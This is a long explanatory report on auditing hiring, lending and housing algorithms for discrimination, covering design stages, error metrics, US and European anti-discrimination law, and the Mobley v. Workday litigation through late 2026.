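# Auditing algorithmic decision systems for discrimination, from design to use

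## What a discrimination audit examines and when

In a discrimination audit, an auditor measures a decision system against a stated standard and reports the result to someone who can act on it. The decision system is the whole process that produces a decision about a person, which usually includes a statistical model, a cut-off on its scores, some rules, and the people who act on the output. Employers use such systems to choose whom to interview, lenders to grant or refuse credit, public agencies to pick cases for investigation, and hospitals to allocate care. The auditor asks whether the system disadvantages a protected group, where in its development the disadvantage arose, and whether the law permits it. A protected group is a group of people who share a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination.

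Many people use "audit" more loosely. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) found that researchers applied the term to almost any empirical study of an algorithm, including reverse engineering, ordinary accuracy tests and studies of political balance in online content. Some of these studies involve no protected group, so a reader who knows only that a firm has "audited" its hiring model can't tell whether the firm tested it for discrimination.

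Such a claim usually lacks a standard. Head and Metaxa point out in *AI Auditing*, a set of university course slides, that the standard may be legal or social. The auditor has to name it before measuring anything, because the same count of rejected applicants can breach one standard and meet another. It also matters who receives the findings. Head and Metaxa recall a study in which commercial face-detection products worked less well on darker-skinned, more feminine faces. Only the companies that the researchers contacted later improved their products.

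### Origins

Civil rights groups developed paired testing to audit landlords and estate agents. Oh and Yinger (2015), in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, traced the earliest housing audits to Manhattan in 1953 and 1954. A Black tester visited a broker's office and asked about a certain type of apartment, and after the tester left, a white tester went in and made the same request. The committee that ran the tests counted a difference in treatment as discrimination and found it in 22 of 27 cases. By 1960 the New York branch of the Congress of Racial Equality, a civil rights organisation, was using the technique to help enforce the city's new fair-housing law. The US Supreme Court upheld its use in enforcement in 1982.

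The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had meanwhile begun using the technique for research. Its first national study, in 1977, included 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas (Turner and James, 2015, *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*). Turner and James explain that research and enforcement need different designs because a researcher wants a representative sample of landlords and the same protocol every time, whereas an enforcement group wants one well-documented encounter that will hold up in court. Anyone reading a software audit still has to ask which of these designs it resembles.

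Researchers later replaced the human testers with written applications, which let them vary one signal and hold the rest fixed. In the best-known study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered about 1,300 job advertisements with résumés under different names. Head and Metaxa report that résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed using the method to study online platforms. (They credit the original audit studies to HUD's economists in the 1970s, but Oh and Yinger found cases some twenty years earlier.) Their opening example was SABRE, American Airlines' reservation system. The company favoured its own flights in the listings, its president defended the practice before Congress, and in 1984 the regulator required reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria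 on request. Sandvig and colleagues sketched five audit designs, from inspecting the code to hiring users who record what a platform shows them. They doubted that reading code would reveal much, because the harm may appear only when the code runs on particular data. They also noted that the early housing researchers wanted to know how common discrimination was among landlords in general, while a platform audit examines one company, which makes it more like investigative reporting than a survey and more likely to meet organised resistance.

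In most of this work, the auditor submits cases and compares the decisions without seeing how they are made. Other work examines how people build the model. Barocas and Selbst (2014), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, an essay that the *California Law Review* published in 2016, argued that a model can inherit the prejudice of earlier decisions without anyone intending it. Barocas and Selbst set out the steps for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, in the *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015). Somebody has to define a "good" employee in measurable terms. The model then learns from past examples, which may be tainted or unrepresentative. The data may describe some groups in too little detail to identify their able members, and a factor that predicts performance may also correlate with group membership. Evolv, a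 company that predicted staff turnover, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of its best predictors, but dropped it because residential segregation links distance to race.

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) distinguish the trainer, a program that learns from past data, from the screener, the scoring rule it produces. For a standard model of this kind, they argue, any discrimination in the screening comes from one or more of three sources: the choice of outcome to predict, the choice of inputs, and the training procedure, including the choice of training data. They attribute any disparity that these do not explain to disadvantages outside the decision process.

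Barocas and Selbst think discrimination by a model can be unusually hard to trace or to explain to a court. Kleinberg and colleagues seem to disagree. They think algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove, because anyone with access can rerun a screening algorithm with one fact changed, which is impossible with a hiring manager. But they add that the builders must keep the training data and other components and open them to inspection, and that without such safeguards detection could become harder than it is now. Which view holds for a given system therefore depends largely on whether the organisation kept its records.

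### The stages at which people make choices

The three choices that Kleinberg and colleagues single out come in the middle of a longer process. People make consequential judgments at eight stages between the first idea for a system and its daily use, and an auditor can ask for evidence specific to each stage.

1. Purpose: managers decide what problem the system should solve and whether a prediction should inform the decision at all, and their business case, contracts and minutes show what they wanted.
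2. Target: the builders choose the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict, such as arrests made by a police officer, and the evidence is its written definition and any note on the alternatives.
3. Data: they choose whose past records the model learns from, which an auditor can check in the stored training set and the number of people from each group in it.
4. Inputs: they choose which facts about a person to collect, construct and offer to the model, and leave a list of variables, ideally with the rejected ones and the reasons.
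5. Model selection: they compare candidate models and keep one, and the log of candidates shows how each performed on data held back from training.
6. Cut-off: someone sets the score at which the decision changes, for example from reject to interview, and the system's settings record the value and the date.
7. Human use: recruiters, loan officers or caseworkers decide how far to follow the output, and the evidence is a log that pairs each recommendation with the final decision.
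8. Monitoring: the organisation decides what to check after launch, how often, and what finding would make it change or withdraw the system, which leaves dated reports, complaints and version histories.

The timing of an audit depends on when this evidence exists. An auditor can reconstruct the early stages only if the builders kept the material, and Kleinberg and colleagues warn that systems that retrain constantly, such as search and advertising, may leave no stored snapshot to examine. If the screener is stored, an auditor can test it before launch by running it on a whole population of test cases, or by changing one fact about one applicant and checking whether the decision changes. An auditor can observe how people respond to the output only after the system is in use.

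Even the settings in use may differ from those the builders intended. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face-recognition product, the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had ignored the 99% confidence threshold it recommended for public safety work. The ACLU replied that it had used the product's default, 80%. Vecchione and colleagues favor testing under actual conditions. That seems right for an audit of a decision system, since applicants and suspects are judged by the system as its operators run it.

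An audit that clears a screening model covers only one stage of hiring and can miss discrimination at later stages. Quillian and colleagues analysed more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in hiring. Only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, and most of the others stopped at the invitation to interview. Substantial further discrimination occurred after the invitation.

### Scores and errors

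A few measures recur at almost every stage, and a small invented example is enough to define them. Suppose an employer hires 100 applicants regardless of their scores and records a year later who performed well. Few real employers do this, so they rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the selective labels problem. The last column shows what would have happened if the employer had used a cut-off score of 0.5.

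| Score | Applicants | Performed well | Performed badly | Decision at a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 18 | 2 | Interview |
| 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 8 | Interview |
| 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 14 | Reject |
| 0.1 | 40 | 4 | 36 | Reject |
| All | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40 interviews, 60 rejections |

The score is the model's estimate of the chance that an applicant will perform well, and the cut-off is the score at which the decision changes. The selection rate is the share of applicants who receive the favourable decision, here 40 of 100, or 40%. A false positive is an applicant who clears the cut-off and then performs badly. The false positive rate is the share of all poor performers who clear the cut-off, here 10 of 60, or about 17%. A false negative is an applicant whom the cut-off excludes but who would have performed well. The false negative rate is the share of all good performers whom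 the cut-off excludes, here 10 of 40, or 25%. The model makes ten errors of each kind, but the rates differ because there are 60 poor performers and 40 good ones. Precision is the share of selected applicants who perform well, here 30 of 40, or 75%.

A model is calibrated if, among people with the same score, the share who perform well matches that score, as it does in every row here (18 of 20 at 0.9, 12 of 20 at 0.6, and so on). Calibration concerns the scores themselves, so it would not change if the employer raised the cut-off to 0.8, but the selection rate would fall to 20%, precision would rise to 90%, and the false negative rate would rise to 55%.

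A "positive" is any case the model flags, so a false positive can help or harm the person flagged. In hiring, a false positive is an applicant whom the model wrongly rates as suitable, and who benefits from the error. The US Federal Trade Commission acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition that allegedly misidentified shoppers as shoplifters, and in that case the false positives were the people harmed.

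An auditor computes these measures for each protected group and compares them. Two of the comparisons have names in the research literature, which Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, defines briefly: statistical parity requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups, and equalized odds requires equal true positive and false positive rates. (The true positive rate is 100% minus the false negative rate.)

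US law uses two concepts of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact, and neither comparison is a legal test. Disparate treatment, closest to what European law calls direct discrimination, means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. In a clear example, the EEOC sued iTutor, alleging that its recruiting software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Disparate impact, closest to indirect discrimination in Europe, occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group more than others without adequate justification. Rental applicants in Massachusetts brought such a claim against SafeRent Solutions, alleging that its tenant-screening program disadvantaged low-income Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers.

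Both cases ended in settlements and are among the 15 US enforcement actions collected in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025). Chien and colleagues criticize technical papers for often reducing disparate treatment to the presence of a protected variable in the model, and disparate impact to any unequal outcome. An auditor who does the same can calculate a figure correctly without addressing any legal question.

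### An example, and the order of work

An employer receives 2,000 applications for a job, 1,200 from group A and 800 from group B. A model scores every application, and the employer selects 528 applicants for interview, 360 from A and 168 from B. It rejects the other 1,472, 840 from A and 632 from B. A and B can be any two groups that the law compares, such as men and women.

An auditor of this system starts with the law, because the legal test determines which groups to compare, at which decision, and what defence the employer may offer. The auditor next examines the design, looking at what the model learned to predict, whose records and which inputs it used, where the employer set the cut-off, and which errors the employer was prepared to accept. The auditor then converts the counts above into selection rates and compares them. In the United States, this comparison often uses the four-fifths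 rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. If there is a disparity, the auditor tests whether the model predicts job performance well enough to justify it, and searches for another model that would serve the employer about as well with a smaller disparity.

As a separate check, the auditor compares how the system treats applications that differ only in a signal of group membership. The auditor then continues to examine the system once it is in use, when recruiters may override it and the pool of applicants may change. How many of these tasks an auditor can do depends on who the auditor is and what access the employer or the law provides. The last task is to judge the audit itself.

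## The legal tests for discrimination

An auditor in the United States begins with the statute that covers the decision. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers disability. The Fair Housing Act applies to housing and home loans, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to credit generally. All five forbid disparate treatment. Each statute's coverage of disparate impact is more contested, and the federal government spent much of 2025 and 2026 trying to narrow that coverage.

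### Disparate treatment by a model

The clearest case of disparate treatment is a model that takes the protected characteristic as an input. Its builders can't defend it by showing that the characteristic improves the predictions. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held unlawful a pension plan that took larger contributions from women because women live longer on average. The Court accepted that the generalisation was true, but reasoned that Title VII protects individuals and that many women die sooner than the average man. In 1991 Congress also barred employers from adjusting test scores, or setting different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even to correct unequal results between groups.

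Using a proxy on purpose is also disparate treatment. *Mobley v. Workday* is a suit against a company whose software employers use to screen job applications. At a hearing in the case, Judge Rita Lin gave the example of a vendor that sells a screening tool knowing that it removes everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the filter. Lin observed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) that apparently nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be.

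A model may also pick up a proxy that nobody chose, which makes intent much harder to show. Derek Mobley, the first claimant, alleged that Workday's tools could infer his race from his degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, and his age from his graduation year, 1995. Lin found this plausible but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because he had argued only that Workday was aware of its tools' effects. Under the precedents that bind her court, being aware of an effect does not amount to intending it. She allowed him to ask to restore the claims if the exchange of evidence before trial produced proof of intent.

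In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court similarly held that an employer who dismisses a worker to stop their pension vesting does not, for that reason alone, discriminate by age, because length of service and age are distinct even though they tend to rise together. The Court did not rule out age discrimination where an employer uses pension status as a stand-in for age.

Two companies can therefore run identical models and face different legal claims. Evolv, the staff-turnover company, dropped commuting distance because of its link to race. A firm that kept the variable because it predicts turnover would have to answer a disparate-impact claim, while one that kept it to hire fewer Black applicants would be liable for disparate treatment. An auditor can't tell these two firms apart by reading their code. The evidence is in the record of who proposed each input and the reason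 they gave. Courts also accept large statistical disparities as part of the proof of intentional discrimination, but disparities seldom prove it alone.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate-impact claims under Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The North Carolina company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were still unlawful because they excluded Black workers and had no significant relation to job performance.

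In 1989, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, the Court made such claims harder to win. At an Alaskan salmon cannery, most cannery workers were nonwhite and most staff in other jobs were white. The Court refused to infer discrimination from that contrast and required the workers to identify the specific practice that had caused it. It also held that the employer need only produce some evidence of a business reason, which the workers would then have to disprove. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress reversed the ruling on business reasons but left the rest in place. Under the 1991 statute, a case has three steps.

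1. The claimant must prove that the employer uses a particular employment practice and that this practice causes a disparate impact. If she shows that the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by proving that another practice would have less disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

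The employer with 2,000 applicants interviewed 30% of group A and 21% of group B, but those rates are only part of what the claimant must show at the first step. She must also show that the model or its cut-off caused the gap, and the employer may reply that something else did, such as a licence requirement that fewer members of group B met. If she succeeds, the employer must show that the score is related to performance in this job. Evidence that the model predicts well for another employer's staff may not be enough. If the employer succeeds, the claimant needs a concrete alternative, such as a second model that the vendor offered and the employer turned down.

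Age and disability claims follow different rules. Under the ADEA, an employer can defeat a disparate-impact claim by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that this defence, unlike business necessity, does not require the employer to consider whether it could have reached its goal in a less harmful way. Under the ADA, a test that screens out an individual because of a disability can be unlawful without any comparison of group rates, unless the employer shows that the test is job-related and necessary. An auditor therefore learns little about disability discrimination from selection rates by group alone. Under Title VII, a claimant who wins a disparate-impact case can get back pay and an order to change the practice, but not compensatory or punitive damages, which Congress reserved for intentional discrimination.

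An employer that discovers a disparity is not always free to correct it. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, examined firefighters for promotion. On the captain's examination, 64% of white candidates passed, against 37.5% of Black candidates and 37.5% of Hispanic candidates. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and firefighters who had done well sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had committed disparate treatment. It could discard the results for a racial reason only if it had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. Besides the disparity, this required strong evidence that the examination was unrelated to the job, or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller disparity.

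*Ricci* matters a good deal to the timing of an audit. The Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to offer everyone a fair opportunity. On this reasoning, comparing possible models before launch looks much safer legally than throwing out a ranking once applicants have their places in it.

The Court gave its most detailed account of causation in a housing case, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A charity complained that the state awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black areas of Dallas and too few in white suburbs. The Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, but it said that claimants must meet a "robust causality requirement", which protects defendants from liability for disparities they did not create. It feared that without this limit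 landlords and agencies would adopt racial quotas to avoid lawsuits. When the case went back to the trial court, the charity lost because it had not tied the disparity to a specific policy. A claimant challenging a lender's scoring model faces a similar difficulty. She may know that the lender rejected her and that its customers are mostly white, but not which part of its process produced that result.

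### The American position in December 2026

Title VII still contains the three steps that Congress wrote in 1991, and only Congress can remove them. The Supreme Court has not overruled *Griggs* or *Inclusive Communities*. However, the agencies that enforce these laws have changed their policy since January 2025.

The EEOC took its guidance on AI in hiring off its website on 27 January 2025. On 23 April the president signed Executive Order 14281, making it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts" and directing agencies to give its enforcement a low priority, as Chang recounts in *Algorithm as Agent*. The order expressly included Title VII. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its rules under Title VI, the part of the 1964 Act that covers recipients of federal funds. Private claimants can still sue. They must first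 file a charge with the EEOC, but they can go to court even if the agency declines to act on it.

The most ambitious step came on 9 June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that its guidelines were unconstitutional, arguing that they push employers towards decisions based on race. The Department presented the opinion as a way of carrying out the executive order. The office did not call the statute itself void, but proposed to save it by treating disparate impact as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination, with three limits.

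The first limit, on business necessity, would require an employer to show only that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are job-related. The second is a strict rule on causation, applying from the first complaint onwards. Under the third, the claimant would have to prove that her alternative is equally effective, counting its cost and other burdens, and she would lose if there were a reasonable dispute about cost or effectiveness. An employer with a scoring model could satisfy the first requirement without much of a study, and few claimants could satisfy the third without access to the employer's data.

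The lawyers had to explain *Griggs*, where the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. They argued that the risk of intent was still serious because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. They also relied on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a recent voting-rights decision in which the Supreme Court limited liability to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. A court could narrow Title VII in the same way.

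Former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply on 1 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, they argued that Title VII has since 1964 forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, whatever the motive. They objected that the Justice Department relied on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci*, and that *Callais* concerned electoral districting. They also warned that the department's opinion would give employers latitude to use AI screening tools that nobody had validated against the job.

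On business necessity, the critics seem to have the stronger argument. Congress placed the burden of proof on the employer in 1991, which would have been odd if it thought courts should presume that tests are job-related. The limit on alternatives has more support. The words "equally effective" do not appear in the statute (the Office of Legal Counsel inserted them in brackets when it paraphrased the third step), but the *Ricci* majority did refer to an "equally valid" alternative. The office also regards even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance, which is hard to reconcile with a statute that can make an employer liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative. Husch Blackwell points out that the office's opinion does not bind the courts.

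The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Guidelines treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it by producing evidence that it measures or predicts something important in the job. Their status has caused some confusion. The Justice Department's lawyers described them as still in effect in June 2026, though they objected to the burden of validation, counting 34 essential items of documentation for a study that compares scores with job performance. On 30 June the EEOC rescinded other documents, on affirmative action. A rescission of the Guidelines themselves was still pending in December. If they are rescinded, employers will lose a familiar standard but will still have a statutory duty to prove job-relatedness.

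The change has gone further in lending. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had long recognised an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test with effect from 21 July 2026, and opponents sued in October. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act itself supports disparate-impact claims, so the suit may matter more than most disputes over regulations. In housing, HUD proposed in January 2026 to remove its own regulation on discriminatory effects. Plaintiffs could still bring disparate-impact claims without that regulation, because the Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act itself allows them.

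States can enforce their own laws regardless of federal policy, so an employer that recruits nationally would be unwise to plan only for federal policy. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025, and fourteen state attorneys general issued their own guidance in September 2026.

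### *Mobley v. Workday*

Mobley's suit against Workday shows how a court applies these tests to screening software. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. Every ruling so far has concerned who may sue, for what and with what evidence, and the court has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Commentators have described several of the rulings imprecisely, so the wording of the orders matters.

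On 12 July 2024 Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed Mobley's disparate-impact claims to proceed and held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who use it. Title VII, the ADEA and the ADA all define an employer to include its agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers handed Workday a traditional part of hiring, rejecting some candidates and recommending others. Lin contrasted this with an employer who sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, a decision in which the spreadsheet's maker takes no part. She rejected the theory that Workday is an employment agency, because Mobley had not alleged that it finds candidates for employers.

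Lin also had to decide whether Mobley had identified a practice, a disparity and a causal link. She accepted the use of algorithmic screening tools as the practice, and she thought his unbroken run of rejections across many employers and industries made a disparity plausible. For causation, she pointed to the number of rejections and their timing, including one that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. The test was lenient because a judge at that stage takes the claimant's factual allegations as true. In an audit, the same evidence would be weak proof of disparate impact.

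Chang argues that the agency theory will survive the withdrawal of the EEOC's guidance because the theory rests on the word "agent" in the statute and its ordinary legal meaning. One difficulty is that an agent normally acts under the control of the person it works for, while an employer can neither inspect nor direct the rules inside a vendor's model. Chang replies that employers keep a sufficient right of control because they can switch features off, override a result or end the contract. An appeals court may examine this question further. When Lin set aside a precedent that protects individual supervisors from suit, one of her reasons was that nobody had alleged that customers keep Workday's tools under tight control.

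On 16 May 2025, Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join his age claim (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). Applicants can join if Workday's AI has scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application since 24 September 2020 and the result was not a recommendation to hire. The employer must also have received that result, or Workday must have rejected the application automatically. Applicants who failed only a criterion that the employer set itself do not qualify, because Workday's role is then like that of the spreadsheet.

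This was a preliminary step whose only effect was to send out notices, although headlines often called it a class action. Chang writes that the collective covers about 1.1 billion processed applications, but in the order, that number is Workday's own count of applications rejected using its software. One person may have sent hundreds of them, and Lin noted that the count did not reflect the conditions that narrow the group.

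On 6 March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the ADEA lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants cannot bring them, as HR Dive (2026) noted, so the question may well reach a higher court. Lin also dismissed the claims under California law and the disability claim of one claimant, a cancer survivor with asthma, with permission to amend. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the complaint described personality tests that might reveal anxiety or depression but contained nothing on how a screening tool would detect cancer or asthma.

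The claimants then supplied an explanation, alleging that the tools could detect medical leave and patterns of absence consistent with treatment and recovery. On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed the amended disability claim to go ahead. She also allowed the California claims, since the claimants now alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in that state. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that she dismissed a new race claim by an Asian American claimant and struck out a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the claimants had not obtained permission to add either. Mealey's reported in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) that she also refused Workday an immediate appeal on the ADEA question.

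The age claim has an advantage over the others because the Justice Department's lawyers expressly left the ADEA out of their June opinion. They reasoned that age does not raise the same constitutional problem as race.

Causation is likely to be the hardest part. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to deny the claimants a class action and to dissolve the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI scored their applications. It says the claimants' expert did not analyse age, for lack of data, and offered no opinion on causation. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. These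 are one side's arguments, and "rejection or silence" is too coarse an outcome to reveal a difference in rates. But comparing employers that enabled a feature with those that did not is the right approach, and an auditor with access to the settings and outcomes could do it properly. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

The claimants will not have Workday's own bias tests as evidence. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that the testing data were privileged because the company's lawyers had curated the data and used the results (Maatman and colleagues, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Strydom (2026) sensibly concludes in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that employers who want to show that their screening is fair should not count on the vendor's tests and will need their own evidence.

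### What claimants allege and obtain

Most cases end before a court reaches the questions that *Mobley* has raised. The iTutor and SafeRent settlements, both among the 15 actions that Chien and colleagues collected, show how differently such claims can be argued. The EEOC needed no statistical theory to bring its case against iTutor, whose alleged age rule rejected more than 200 applicants. The company paid $365,000. The applicants who sued SafeRent had to argue from the effects of its tenant score, which they said gave weight to credit history but not to the housing vouchers that would have paid much of the rent. SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million and, for five years, to stop giving landlords a score for voucher holders unless an outside body had validated it.

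Other agencies have relied on laws that don't mention discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission treated Rite Aid's use of face recognition as an unfair business practice, and in 2023 the company accepted a five-year ban on using it. An auditor who considers only civil rights statutes may overlook this kind of legal risk.

The settlement closest to an audit of a predictive model is the Massachusetts attorney general's $2.5 million agreement with Earnest, a student-loan company, in July 2025. She alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate of the college an applicant had attended, and that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. She also alleged that a separate rule automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card, and that the company had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Earnest agreed to written policies, regular testing and reports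 to her office. A state can evidently pursue disparate-impact claims while federal agencies retreat from them. But like the others, Earnest settled, so no court decided how large a disparity would have been unlawful or whether the default rate was a justified input.

### European and British law

The European Union's equality directives distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. The defendant can't justify it outside a few listed exceptions, such as genuine occupational requirements and some differences of age. The claimant doesn't have to prove a discriminatory motive, which makes the concept wider than disparate treatment in the United States.

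In Britain, using a proxy for a protected characteristic can be direct discrimination. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council gave free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The council meant to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination because the criterion was tied to sex. A model input that tracks a protected characteristic that closely might also be direct discrimination, even if nobody chose it for that reason. Most proxies track the characteristic less closely and fall under indirect discrimination.

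Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the defendant can justify it under a proportionality test. The defendant must show that it has a legitimate aim, that the practice is an appropriate way of achieving it, and that a less harmful measure would not achieve it as well. Courts may also weigh the harm against the importance of the aim. A lender that wants to limit defaults has a legitimate aim, but it must also show that its model predicts default and that inputs that disadvantage the group less would not predict it about as well. In the United States, the claimant must prove that an alternative exists. In Europe, the defendant must address alternatives as part of its defence, so an organisation should document its search for them from the start.

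A claimant in Europe must first establish facts from which the court may presume discrimination, and the burden of proof then shifts to the defendant. Secrecy can work against the defendant. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice considered a pay system so opaque that employees could not tell how their employer set their wages. It held that once a woman showed that women on average earned less than men, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. This reasoning seems to fit an unexplained algorithmic score well.

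Britain's Equality Act 2010 uses nearly the same definitions, and its test is whether a practice is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a civil-service test that ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates. Nobody could explain the gap, and the Court held that the claimants did not have to. They had to show that the test put the group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered that disadvantage themselves by failing. A claimant facing a model whose workings nobody can explain would be in much the same position, and would probably have a stronger case than under the American requirement of robust causality.

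European courts have not fixed how large a disadvantage must be to count. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a British rule protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years' service, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met in 1985. The Court of Justice thought this was not, on its face, a considerable difference, but said that a smaller gap could count if it persisted over a long period. A majority of the House of Lords later found that the gap had persisted and did count, but the House held that the rule was justified. The women's rate was 89% of the men's, which would have passed the four-fifths rule.

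*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) reviews the European case law and concludes that there is no consistent numerical threshold for discrimination. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare and how much disadvantage is too much, and they often rely on common sense more than on statistics. The paper infers that developers can't write the legal test into software, and proposes that organisations publish a standard set of group comparisons for courts to interpret. An auditor who certifies a system as lawful in Europe because a ratio exceeds 0.80 is applying a test that European judges don't use.

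### Evidence for each legal question

An auditor can plan an audit by matching each legal question with the evidence that would answer it. The last column lists findings that auditors and companies may offer instead of that evidence.

| Legal question | Evidence that helps to answer it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone use a protected characteristic, or choose a proxy for it on purpose? (US disparate treatment) | List of inputs, settings, and messages or minutes that give the reasons for each input | Knowledge that the system has unequal effects |
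| Does a specific practice cause the disparity? (US, first step) | Outcomes by group at the stage in question; comparisons with the feature switched on and off | An imbalance in the whole workforce or customer base |
| Is the practice job-related and necessary? (US, second step) | A study that links scores to performance in this job | A vendor's general claim of accuracy |
| Did the employer refuse a less discriminatory alternative? (US, third step) | Results for a concrete alternative, its costs, and a record of the refusal | The suggestion that a better model must exist |
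| Is the vendor liable as an agent? (*Mobley*) | Contract, and logs that show which features the employer enabled and what the software did with each application | Use of the vendor's platform to collect applications |
| Does a neutral practice put a group at a particular disadvantage? (EU and UK) | Rates among comparable people, preferably over several years | A pass or fail against a fixed ratio |
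| Is the practice proportionate? (EU and UK) | A written aim, evidence that the system serves it, and tests of less harmful options | A saving in cost by itself |

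## Auditing the prediction target, the data and the inputs

The choice of target, data or inputs can disadvantage a group even if nobody mentions race, sex or age. An audit starts with the target because every later measure of accuracy depends on it.

### The target

An employer wants good employees, and a hospital wants to find the patients who most need care. Databases don't record either quality directly, so the prediction target has to be a recorded proxy. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from hiring: the number of sales a representative closes, whether a flight attendant stays for a year, and the average rating clients give a tutor.

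Any measure of job performance used as a prediction target captures only part of the job. Sales figures omit politeness to customers and help to colleagues, and student ratings of teachers are known to be biased. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this definition puts them at a disadvantage even if they outperform their colleagues in other ways.

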